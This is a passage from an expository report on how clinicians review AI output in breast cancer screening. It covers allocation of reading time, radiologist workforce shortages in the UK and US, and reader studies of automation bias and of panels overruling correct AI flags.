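A department that cannot read every examination in full can still choose which ones get the most time. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats this choice as an optimisation problem. With a fixed amount of human effort, the department leaves some cases to the algorithm alone and divides the effort among the others to minimise the total expected error. An extra minute should go to the case where it will prevent the most error. This is not always the riskiest case, because some errors remain no matter how long someone checks.

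Suppose the programme has only 444 hours, which allows 16 seconds per examination. The 10,000 women with the highest AI scores, including those the AI flags, account for 60 of the 120 cancers it missed, and the other 90,000 account for the remaining 60. Suppose also that the catch rate after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/24.2), a simple version of the curve that Bartolucci and Vivo use. This gives 71% at 30 seconds, and each further second adds less than the one before.

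If every examination gets 16 seconds, readers catch 58 of the 120 missed cancers. The best division of the same total time gives about 64 seconds to each of the 10,000 high-scoring examinations and just under 11 seconds to each of the other 90,000, and readers then catch 77. If the total reading time were much smaller, below about 148 hours, the best division would leave the 90,000 lower-scoring examinations unread.

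The gain depends on whether the AI's scores indicate which examinations contain the cancers it missed. If the 120 missed cancers were spread evenly over all 100,000 women, readers would catch only about 50 under the uneven division, fewer than under equal reading. A service therefore needs good evidence about its low-scoring examinations before it reduces the time spent reading them, and it will struggle to get that evidence once nobody reads them carefully.

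Raghu and colleagues tested their approach on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to look for diabetic eye disease. Individual doctors were wrong about roughly 5.5% of the images and the algorithm about 4%, while the best division of work between them reduced errors to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images, so several doctors could read each of the remaining ones. Expecting zero errors on a similar share of screening mammograms would be rash, because a test set of ordinary size contains few cancers. The average error rate also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

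More recent models decide case by case whether to refer an AI answer to a limited group of experts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected loss from accepting the answer with the loss from adding a case to the queue, including the delay to later cases. The cut-off depends on the backlog, so an uncertain answer that would be reviewed when the queue is short might go out unreviewed when it is long. The paper's system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. It therefore starts with pessimistic assumptions about the AI and refers more cases than its estimates alone would justify. If it began accepting answers too early, it would stop collecting the evidence that could show this was a mistake.

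Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a similar model for moderating online posts, assumes that reviewers correct every wrong decision they see. Both in effect set the catch rate at 100%. If a reviewer catches only 39% of errors, a referral prevents only 39% of the harm calculated under that assumption, so some referrals that look worthwhile are not worth the queue they cause.

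Other models add practical limits. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) gives each expert a maximum number of cases per period, because a team with enough capacity over a month can still have too little on a particular day. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) includes the cost of hiring. If the AI filters out more cases before review, the organisation needs fewer reviewers but misses more of the cases it was looking for.

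### False alarms and other costs outside the formula

The catch-rate formula counts only cancers that the AI missed, so a reviewer could score 100% by recalling every woman. A second formula covers the AI's false alarms. If the reviewer correctly dismisses a share *d* of them, the number of healthy women recalled because of the AI is:

*N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × (1 − *d*)

With the 95% specificity and 80% catch rate for false alarms assumed earlier, the reviewer in the worked example would still recall 994 healthy women, more than the 600 who have cancer. The reviewer's own false alarms would add to this number. According to *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, anxiety after a false alarm can last up to three years, and the women affected are less likely to come back for later screening. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked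 AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* points out that unnecessary recalls also take up staff and resources at the breast centre. If the same radiologists run the follow-up clinic, they have less time for reading.

The first formula also leaves out cancers that the AI flags correctly but the reviewer dismisses. If the reviewer dismissed 5% of the 480 correct flags in the example, 24 more cancers would go undetected. In Strigini and colleagues' figures, readers would miss about 17% of cancers even if the AI marked every one. The formula also weights all cancers equally, although a delay does more harm when a tumour grows quickly.

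Finally, a catch rate measured in a study may not hold in routine work, because researchers often include far more cancers, and more difficult ones, than a screening service sees. When Strigini and colleagues raise the share of difficult cancers from 10% to 20% to represent such a trial, the catch rate falls from 54% to about 40%, although the reader performs just as well on each type of cancer. A service can correct for this if it knows the mix of cases. Changes in how readers behave are much harder to correct for. They may search less carefully in routine screening, where fewer than one in a hundred women has cancer, than in a trial where cancer is far more common.

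## How many radiologists there are and how much time they have

When a hospital asks clinicians to check AI output, its existing radiologists usually have to fit the work into their working week. The most complete recent figures on radiologists' numbers and hours come from the UK, where the Royal College of Radiologists surveys every NHS radiology department each year. The departments' clinical directors began responding to the latest census in September 2025, and every department responded.

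### The UK shortfall

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in 2026, put the shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, equivalent to 2,313 full-time posts. The shortfall averages 30% in teaching hospitals and 43% in small acute hospitals, and by region it ranges from 16% in South East Scotland to 50% in the north of Scotland. The College expects the overall shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 if current trends continue.

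The College estimates how many radiologists the NHS would need to meet demand within their contracted hours, then subtracts the number it has. It gives the shortfall as a percentage of the number needed. At the end of 2025 the NHS had 4,396 WTE permanent consultants and 466 WTE locums, who fill temporary gaps, for a total of 4,862. It needed 7,175, so it was short by 2,313, or 32%. Closing the gap would require 48% more consultants than the 4,862 it had.

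Departments make up for the 32% shortfall in radiologists by paying for overtime and sending scans to outside companies, so fewer than 32% of scans go unread. The size of the shortfall depends on how much work the College thinks one radiologist can do in an hour. If checking AI output added a minute to every scan, the NHS would need more radiologists for the same number of patients, and the shortfall would grow even if no radiologists left.

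Earlier forecasts of the radiologist shortfall have not held up well. In its *Clinical radiology census report 2019*, the Royal College of Radiologists reported a shortfall of 33% and forecast 43% by 2024, but its later figure for 2024 was 29%. Its *Clinical radiology workforce census 2022* forecast 40% within five years, and the latest census forecasts that level for 2030. The College has changed its method over time, so the figures are hard to compare. For example, it now describes 32% as the largest shortfall since at least 2019, although its 2019 report gave 33%. Demand has still grown faster than staffing. In England, complex imaging such as CT and MRI rose by 9% between the financial years 2023/24 and 2024/25, while the number of UK consultants grew by 4.3%.

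The Royal College of Radiologists has an interest in the results of its censuses. Its report *The state of the diagnostic imaging and cancer workforce in England* describes the College as a charity and membership body and calls for more training places. The respondents also have an interest. The College's web page about its censuses reports that 8 in 10 clinical directors used the data to make the case for funding in their own hospitals. This is a minor concern for the staff counts, which anyone with access to employment records could check. It matters more for the estimate of how many radiologists the NHS needs and for the directors' opinions.

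Radiologists are in short supply both because too few people are qualified and because hospitals lack the money to hire some of those who are. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, double the share in 2024. Only 70% of the doctors who finished their radiology training in 2024 had become consultants within a year. One radiologist who passed the specialist examination in March 2025 could not get a job until December because hospitals kept cancelling posts.

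### Radiologists per head of population

The UK has few radiologists by international standards. The table gives the College's figures per 100,000 people, except Bulgaria's, which comes from AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*.

| Country or group | Radiologists per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Sweden | 27.0 |
| Italy | 23.3 |
| Denmark | 15.8 |
| France | 13.1 |
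| OECD average | 12.8 |
| EU average | 12.7 |
| UK | 10.3 |
| Malta | 6.7 |
| Bulgaria | 5.1 |

Countries may count their radiologists differently. The UK figure includes resident doctors, who are still in training, and 41% of UK consultants work less than full time. AuntMinnieEurope suggests that a headcount may therefore understate how far the UK lags behind other countries, but this is true only if part-time work is less common among radiologists in those countries.

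Even a perfect count would not show how long a radiologist can spend on a scan. The average time is:

minutes per scan = 60 × number of radiologists × reporting hours for each / number of scans

Sweden has 2.6 times as many radiologists per head as the UK, but a Swedish radiologist has 2.6 times as long for each scan only if the two countries perform the same number of scans per head and their radiologists spend the same amount of time reporting. Suppose two regions each have 100,000 people and 10 radiologists, and each radiologist spends 840 hours a year reporting. If one region performs 30,000 scans a year and the other 60,000, the average scan gets about 17 minutes in the first and 8 in the second. A count of radiologists also leaves out other staff who read images, such as the radiographers who read some of the screening mammograms in England.

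### A consultant's working week

The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that UK consultants spend 48% of their time reporting scans. A full-time consultant works about 42 hours a week, so roughly 20 hours go to reporting. For about 7 of those hours, the consultant is also teaching a resident doctor who is present. These figures are averages, and the College stresses that workloads vary widely.

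Meetings at which specialists from several fields discuss individual patients take up another 16% of consultants' time, including preparation, which is 60% more time than in 2015. Advising other doctors and deciding which scan a patient needs take 10%. A hospital could therefore cut consultants' other work to give them more time to read images, instead of having them read faster, but most of that work also affects patients.

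Consultant radiologists' contracts set aside time for training, teaching, research and improving the service, but the typical allowance has fallen from eight hours a week in 2015 to six. A radiologist who wanted to study an AI tool's past mistakes would probably have to do so in these hours. The College's medical director for clinical radiology says that measures of reporting speed leave out duties such as evaluating and overseeing AI. A hospital that cut these hours to preserve the time for reading each scan could therefore leave radiologists less time to learn how the software fails.

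### Projections for the United States

*State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025*, from HRSA, the federal agency that monitors health staffing, counted 39,980 active radiologists in 2023, excluding residents. Of these, 33,776 were treating patients, or roughly 10 per 100,000 people in a population of about 335 million. The UK has about 7 per 100,000, also excluding residents. The true gap is probably smaller, because the US figure counts people and the UK figure counts full-time posts.

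HRSA also expects the country to have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038, according to *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038* from Becker's Physician Leadership. The American College of Radiology points out that this is slightly better than the 88% expected for physicians as a whole.

The American College's research body, the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, has projected supply and demand to 2055. For supply, Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, in *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, used Medicare records to estimate how likely radiologists are to leave after a given number of years in practice, then added those whom residency programmes would train. For demand, Christensen, Drake and colleagues, in *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, applied recent insurance claims, broken down by age, sex and type of insurance, to population forecasts. According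 to Applied Radiology's *Studies Shed Light on Future Radiologist Workforce Shortage*, the number of radiologists would rise by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055 without more residency places, and imaging would rise by 16.9% to 26.9%, depending on the type of scan. The present shortage would therefore change little.

Projected growth in the number of radiologists depends on how many leave. The share leaving each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. If departures stay at the level seen since the pandemic, the American College of Radiology expects the workforce to grow by 20.9%, less than the 25% growth it projects for CT.

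The demand projection rests on a more doubtful assumption, that people of each age will keep having as many scans as they do now. The projected growth of 26.9% over 32 years is less than 1% a year. In the UK, the number of complex scans that radiologists had to report rose by an average of 5.9% a year between 2020 and 2025. If American doctors also order more scans per patient, demand could outgrow the projection within a few years. Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* reports radiologists' doubts about forecasting staff numbers 30 years ahead. Software might also change how long a scan takes to read over that period.

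About 69% of American radiologists surveyed in 2023 thought their organisation had too few staff, according to Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*.

### Breast screening readers

General workforce figures can hide shortages in particular fields. The Royal College of Radiologists expects 22% of UK consultants with a special interest in breast imaging to retire within five years, about the same as the 21% for all consultants. In the United States, the American College of Radiology found that subspecialists were 37% more likely than generalists to leave the workforce. The country has about 4 breast imaging radiologists per 100,000 women aged 40 and over, according to Imaging Technology News (2026), which drew on a report about supply and demand in breast imaging.

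That is one breast radiologist for every 25,000 women. If each woman had a mammogram every two years and general radiologists read none of them, each breast radiologist would read 12,500 a year, two and a half times the minimum for a reader in England. The reading would take about 220 hours at 63 seconds each, the slower of the two times given earlier for double reading without AI. A consultant who reported for 20 hours a week, 42 weeks a year, would have 840 reporting hours, so screening mammograms would take up about a quarter of them. Giving every mammogram a second human reader would raise that to about half.

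These figures are rough, but they suggest that breast radiologists spend much of their time on work other than reading screening mammograms, such as ultrasound scans, biopsies and clinics for women recalled after screening. A hospital could be badly short of breast radiologists even if its screening mammograms took very little time to read. Software that shortened the reading would then relieve only part of the shortage.

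### Whether AI has saved time

Three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI. The Royal College of Radiologists asked the departments' directors how each kind of AI tool had affected workloads.

| Use of AI | Departments using it | Less work | No change | More work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 58% | 13% | 73% | 15% |
| Acquiring images | 41% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Prioritising images | 26% | 23% | 70% | 8% |
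| Scheduling staff | 13% | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Managing referrals and appointments | 12% | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 76% | 0% |

The last three columns are percentages of the departments that use each tool, and some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding. For image interpretation, the use that most often calls for human review, slightly more directors reported extra work than reported less work. Among all departments, including those without image interpretation tools, only about 8% had less work because of the tools.

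The College suggests that AI may make scans take longer to read by giving the radiologist more information to consider. One radiologist told it that AI helped with some aspects of acute stroke scans but slowed reporting, because the radiologist had to check the AI result, often concluded that it was wrong, and then had to explain the disagreement in the report. Azeem Alam's account of lung nodule software, described earlier, was similar. Another respondent thought that AI probably helped with prostate MRI, though it had taken a long time to install. These are individual comments, so they don't establish how common such experiences are.

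Tools for drafting reports and prioritising images did better, although the College points out that prioritising may only reorder the queue. Report drafting had the best results, but so few departments use it that a handful of different answers would noticeably change the percentages.

All these answers are directors' impressions of the 12 months before the survey, and nobody timed the readings. A director may not notice that a tool saves or adds a few seconds per scan, even though this amounts to hours over thousands of scans. Some tools were new and may have caused more work while staff learned to use them. The answers also describe software from 2024 and 2025, and later products may well be better.

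A tool that leaves workload unchanged may still help radiologists find more disease in the same time. In a separate question about productivity, 28% of the departments that had introduced AI reported an improvement and 61% reported no effect. Additional administrative support and a wider mix of staff did better, with 70% reporting an improvement. In screening trials, AI has replaced some human readings, which saves time more directly than adding marks to a scan that a radiologist reads anyway.

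### How shortage affects the reading of scans

A department that is short of radiologists can let scans wait, shorten each reading, or pass scans to other readers. The evidence is strongest for waiting. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, NHS departments failed to report more than a million imaging studies within the 28-day target in 2024/25, including nearly half a million complex scans. Also, 79% of clinical directors knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays, which the directors attributed to staff shortages. The number of patients waiting for a scan is a less useful measure, because that wait also depends on scanners and the staff who operate them.

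Radiology Business' *Imaging interpretation turnaround times more than double over a decade* describes a study of nearly 2.6 million outpatient scans of American Medicare patients. The average time from scan to interpretation rose from 2 hours 11 minutes in 2014 to 4 hours 37 minutes in 2023. It rose by 63% for ordinary X-rays and by 318% for CT. An update covered by Imaging Technology News (2026) found that it rose another 27% in 2024.

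The researchers concluded that the radiology workforce had reached its maximum capacity, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging exam interpretation times show sharp increase*. They inferred this from insurance claims, which record when a scan was taken and interpreted but not how busy the radiologist was. Interpretation times could also have risen because, for example, practices started to put outpatient scans behind emergencies more often. The timing does fit the researchers' explanation. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports that 87% of the increase up to 2023 came after 2021, and the queueing formula given earlier predicts such a steep rise when radiologists have almost no spare time.

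A longer wait does not by itself make the review worse. After waiting four hours, a scan may get two minutes of a radiologist's attention or twenty, and the turnaround time would be almost the same.

The staffing figures make it plausible that radiologists now spend less time on each scan, but none of these sources measures this. Over five years, growth of 5.9% a year in complex scans and 3.9% a year in consultants amounts to 33% more scans and 21% more consultants, or about 10% more scans per consultant. If consultants had read all of these scans without each working more reporting hours, the average time per scan would have fallen by about 9%. But departments also paid for overtime and sent scans elsewhere, so the actual fall may have been smaller or zero.

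Economic modelling commissioned by the Royal College of Radiologists assumes that productivity will rise by 1.9% a year, in line with NHS England's targets, or 21% over ten years. If all of that came from faster reading, radiologists would spend 17% less time on each scan, although better computers or more administrative help could provide some of the gain instead. Finding out whether faster reading leads to more errors requires experiments, because workforce counts don't measure errors.

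The same census has much better data on who reads the scans. NHS hospitals' own staff read only 62% of CT scans and 66% of MRI scans within their contracted hours. Hospitals pay staff overtime to read another 10% of CTs and 11% of MRIs, and outsource 28% of CTs and 24% of MRIs to teleradiology companies, whose radiologists read the images remotely. Overtime, outsourcing and short-term locums together cost £362 million in 2025, enough to pay the salaries of 3,033 full-time consultants.

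It is much less certain that these readers are worse. The College estimates that about three in ten NHS consultants also do some work for teleradiology companies, so the outside reader may well be a colleague from another hospital. Most clinical directors (86%) were concerned about the quality of outsourced reports, but the College adds that doctors tend to distrust such reports no matter who wrote them. It gives no error rates for outside or in-house readers. An outside reader may still know less about the hospital's patients or the typical mistakes of its AI tool.

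There is clearer evidence that locums are less specialised. Generalists make up 34% of locum consultants and 4% of permanent ones. Locums are 19% of the consultant workforce in small acute hospitals, compared with 8% in larger hospitals. A generalist may be able to dismiss an obvious AI false alarm on a chest scan but be less likely than a lung specialist to notice a faint nodule that the software missed.

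In the United States, nonphysicians such as nurse practitioners have taken over some of the reading. Their share of office-based Medicare imaging rose from 2.52% in 2013 to 5.47% in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Share of nonphysician practitioners' imaging interpretation doubles*. Newswise's *NPP imaging interpretation share more than doubled between 2013 and 2022* reports that the share more than doubled even for CT and MRI. The researchers attribute the growth to a 141% increase in the number of such practitioners treating Medicare patients, though a shortage of radiologists may also have contributed.

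Outsourcing scans does not always relieve the hospital's own radiologists. Nine in ten UK clinical directors were concerned about the extra work it creates, such as double-checking the returned reports. One complained that staff spend a disproportionate amount of time on queries and on re-reporting outsourced scans. A radiologist in such a department may have to review another doctor's report as well as the AI's output.

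## Reader studies with wrong and disputed AI advice

In a reader study, clinicians interpret old cases whose outcomes the researchers already know. The researchers can select cases that an AI system got wrong and count how often readers correct it, which makes these studies the most direct way to measure a catch rate. Readers in these studies have followed wrong advice and also rejected correct advice.

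### Cancers that the AI missed

The catch rates of 71% and 39% in the earlier worked example match those in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with commercial software from Lunit, which marked any region it scored 10 or more on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. It was right on the other 32, marking 26 cancers and passing 6 healthy women.

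On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (ten cancers found) and 39% with it (five or six). On the AI's 14 false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21% without AI (three healthy women correctly cleared) to 39% with it (five or six).

Hall (2026) is too generous in concluding, in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that false alarms pose comparatively little risk to a reader's judgement, because readers using the AI still recalled about 61% of these healthy women. Readers did better with the AI than without it, possibly because the software showed a score beside each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software marked three spots, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when reading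 alone, but only two did with the AI. A reader already worried about a spot may have found a score of 35% reassuring.

Whether AI helps such readers overall depends on how often it misses a cancer. If it flags 80% of cancers, as in the worked example, a 32-percentage-point fall in readers' detection of the other 20% means they miss an additional 6.4% of all cancers. To make up for this, their detection rate for the cancers that the AI flags would have to rise by 8 percentage points. With an AI sensitivity of 90%, it would have to rise by about 3.6 points. Readers who already find nearly all of these cancers without AI have little room to improve.

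All ten readers worked without AI first and with it second. Having seen the cases before should, if anything, have made the cancers easier to find the second time, so familiarity probably didn't cause the fall in sensitivity. But readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, regardless of the AI's marks. That would explain why they found fewer of the 14 cancers and passed more of the 14 healthy women. The 26 cancers that the AI marked can help test this, since readers who were less willing to recall anyone would have found fewer of those too. A study in which half of the readers start with the AI would better separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading order.

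### Whether the readers' gaze explains the fall

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without the AI and 0.44 with it. On the false alarms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 seconds without the AI to 0.54 with it. Fixations didn't change when the AI was right. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract gives them for the false alarms.

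The researchers concluded that readers missed lesions because they searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, makes a stronger claim in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism".

The drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain, on its own, why a typical reader missed four or five more of the 14 cancers. Readers took a median of 25 seconds over examinations without any AI marks, so a fall from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second means about 11 fixations instead of 12. However, an average over the whole examination could hide a larger change around the tumour. A reader can miss a tumour by never looking at it or by looking at it and judging it harmless, and only a count of fixations on each tumour would show which happened.

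Readers also looked more briefly at the false alarms, but their decisions on those cases improved, whereas their decisions on the other set had worsened. Perhaps the AI result made readers more confident that a case was normal, so they looked less and recalled fewer cases. The change in gaze would then be a by-product of the change in judgement.

An earlier eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found a benefit from a similar shift in attention. Radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, while spending more fixation time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This search is efficient when the cancer is in a suspicious area, but if the AI has not marked the cancer, readers may spend less time on the tissue that contains it.

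Marks also take time to check. In the Nottingham study, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Nine extra seconds on each of 10,000 examinations would add 25 hours of reading. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites another experiment in which radiologists took 89 seconds when they reached the right answer despite a wrong AI suggestion, against 79 seconds on average. However, cases that an AI gets wrong may be slower to read anyway.

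Taib and colleagues advise vendors to set thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers, reasoning that readers may dismiss the extra false alarms. They add that this should not increase the number of marks. These two aims conflict for any given software, so a vendor would need a more accurate system to achieve both.

### Experience and the order of reading

Radiologists knew before the Nottingham study that wrong advice could mislead experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. The researchers chose a suggested grade for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

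| Radiologists | Correct grades when the advice was right | Correct grades when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, but they still gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the advice was wrong. Experience helped most clearly against suggestions that were too high, which correspond to false alarms. On a measure of how far readers followed such suggestions, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 and very experienced ones 1.2.

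The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, because the experiment compared it with correct advice and included no readings without advice. Correct advice probably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone, so part of the gap reflects that benefit. A wrong grade also doesn't always change the woman's care, since BI-RADS has two grades for findings that need no further tests.

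AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later experiment, led by Pesapane, that did include readings without AI. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own decision. When they saw it after forming a first opinion, they changed a correct opinion to match it in 33.9% of cases.

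This result counts somewhat against the idea that reading first protects the reader's independence. Radiologists who had already made a correct judgement were not much more likely to keep it. The difference between the two orders was about 2 percentage points, or four cases out of 180, which is well within chance. With only six readers, the experiment cannot rule out a larger benefit. Even without one, a hospital that records first opinions can see afterwards when the AI changed them.

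In a later session, the same readers also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI, and they followed wrong advice about half as often (17.8% and 17.2%). Every reader did this session last, after seeing the cases twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. When wrong advice came first and without heatmaps, the least experienced readers followed it in 41.7% of cases, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced.

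In other fields, experience has protected some readers much better. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with AI false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm scans as normal without the AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers.

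A tool can improve readers' overall performance even when they rarely correct it. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI raised readers' score from 68.9% to 90.0% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect performance scores 100%. Yet when the AI missed a finding, readers went along with it 70% of the time, and they followed 76% of its false alarms. The AI was wrong in only 12% of cases, so its help with the others outweighed the errors that readers accepted. A hospital that looked only at the overall score would not see how few of the AI's mistakes its reviewers were catching.

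### Panels that overruled correct flags

Readers can also harm patients by rejecting the AI's advice when it is right. Warren and colleagues, whose study of AI as a second reader was discussed earlier, analysed 45,602 of 50,000 women. They excluded the rest, mostly because the software could not process their images. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, carried out 8,732 arbitrations: 3,449 under ordinary double reading and 5,283 with the AI in place of the second reader. The researchers followed the women for 39 months, so they also counted cancers that nobody had found at the original screen.

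They mainly tested whether the AI arrangement was non-inferior to ordinary double reading, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without, a difference of 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). The lower end of the interval is above −5, so the AI arrangement was non-inferior on sensitivity. It was also non-inferior on specificity, which was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without.

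The 5-point margin is fairly generous. An arrangement could have missed up to 36 more of the 723 cancers and still counted as non-inferior. It could also have recalled more than 2,200 extra women among the 44,879 who were healthy, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have set a smaller margin for specificity. The result was much better than either limit.

Sensitivity was below 50% only because the follow-up added interval cancers and cancers that readers found at the next screening round. The table gives the number of each kind of cancer, calculated from the published percentages.

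| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Double reading: flagged by either reader | Double reading: recalled after arbitration | With AI: flagged by the reader or the AI | With AI: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

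Before arbitration, the AI arrangement flagged 70 more cancers than two human readers did. After arbitration, it led by only nine, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that estimated the benefit from the AI's flags alone would therefore greatly overestimate it. In a companion paper, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing one reader with the same AI before arbitration raised the modelled cancer detection rate by 17.7% to 20.2%, depending on the arbitration rule.

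The panels overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly recalled. Of these cancers, 13 had been found at the original screen, 28 appeared between screens and 52 were found at the next screen. The panels also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms (74%), avoiding about 25 unnecessary recalls for each cancer they dismissed.

The panels seem to have been unable to tell the harder cancers from false alarms. According to the published sensitivities, the AI recalled roughly 105 of the women whose cancers appeared between screens or at the next one. The panels overruled it on 80 of them, or about 76%, almost the same share as for false alarms. They therefore discarded most of the extra detections that made the AI useful. They overruled it on only about 4% of the cancers that the original readers had found.

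The AI's marks were part of the problem. Experts had recorded the cancer's position for 84 of the 93 women, and the AI had marked the wrong place for 36 of them. For another 20, it had marked the cancer but also drawn boxes elsewhere, which may have distracted the panel. It had marked only the cancer for 24 women, and the remaining four had several cancers, of which the AI had found one. A recall also does not guarantee a diagnosis, since some of the 80 women might have had normal follow-up tests if their cancers were still too small to find.

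Panels may also have dismissed the flags because of earlier mammograms. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with 51% of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arrangement. The readers knew that the software did not use those images. If a suspicious area looked the same as it had three years before, a panel could reasonably judge it harmless, although a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said the AI was unreliable when earlier images existed, and 15 said they only "somewhat trusted" it.

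Distrust of AI can help as well as harm. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. The second readers also dismissed a few of the AI's correct flags. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

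In the study by Warren and colleagues, replacing a reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings, or cut it by 46% once the researchers allowed for women whose images the AI could not process. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. The researchers assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, and put the overall time saving at 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Applying the same assumption to their published counts gives only 33% and 34%, close to the 32% in the companion paper. A third of the reading time would still be a large saving for a short-staffed service, as long as it has enough people qualified to arbitrate.

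Google developed the AI, trained the readers to use it and employed several of the study's authors, though the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the study. In Google's account, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) describe the 93 overruled cancers as a downside of arbitration and call for work on building experts' trust. They do not mention that the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them, or say how many false alarms the panels removed. Greater trust would help only if readers trusted the correct flags more than the wrong ones. Otherwise, panels that accepted more of the AI's flags would recall many more healthy women for each extra cancer found.

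### How radiologists weigh an AI prediction

Economists have tried to measure how much weight readers give to AI and how much they should give it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists through companies that provide remote reading. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions on old chest X-rays, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

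The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the radiologists' yes-or-no judgements matched the specialists' 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. Seeing the predictions improved the radiologists' performance when the AI was very confident but worsened it when the AI was uncertain. The predictions also helped when the radiologists were unsure and worsened their performance when they were confident. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their performance.

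Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing benefit to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as separate evidence even though both had looked at the same X-ray. A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how the mistakes interact:

odds with AI = odds without AI × *R*^*b*

Here *R* measures how much more common the AI's output is in patients with the disease than in those without it, and *b* is the weight the radiologist gives that output. A *b* of 1 is full weight, and anything lower means the radiologist underweights the AI.

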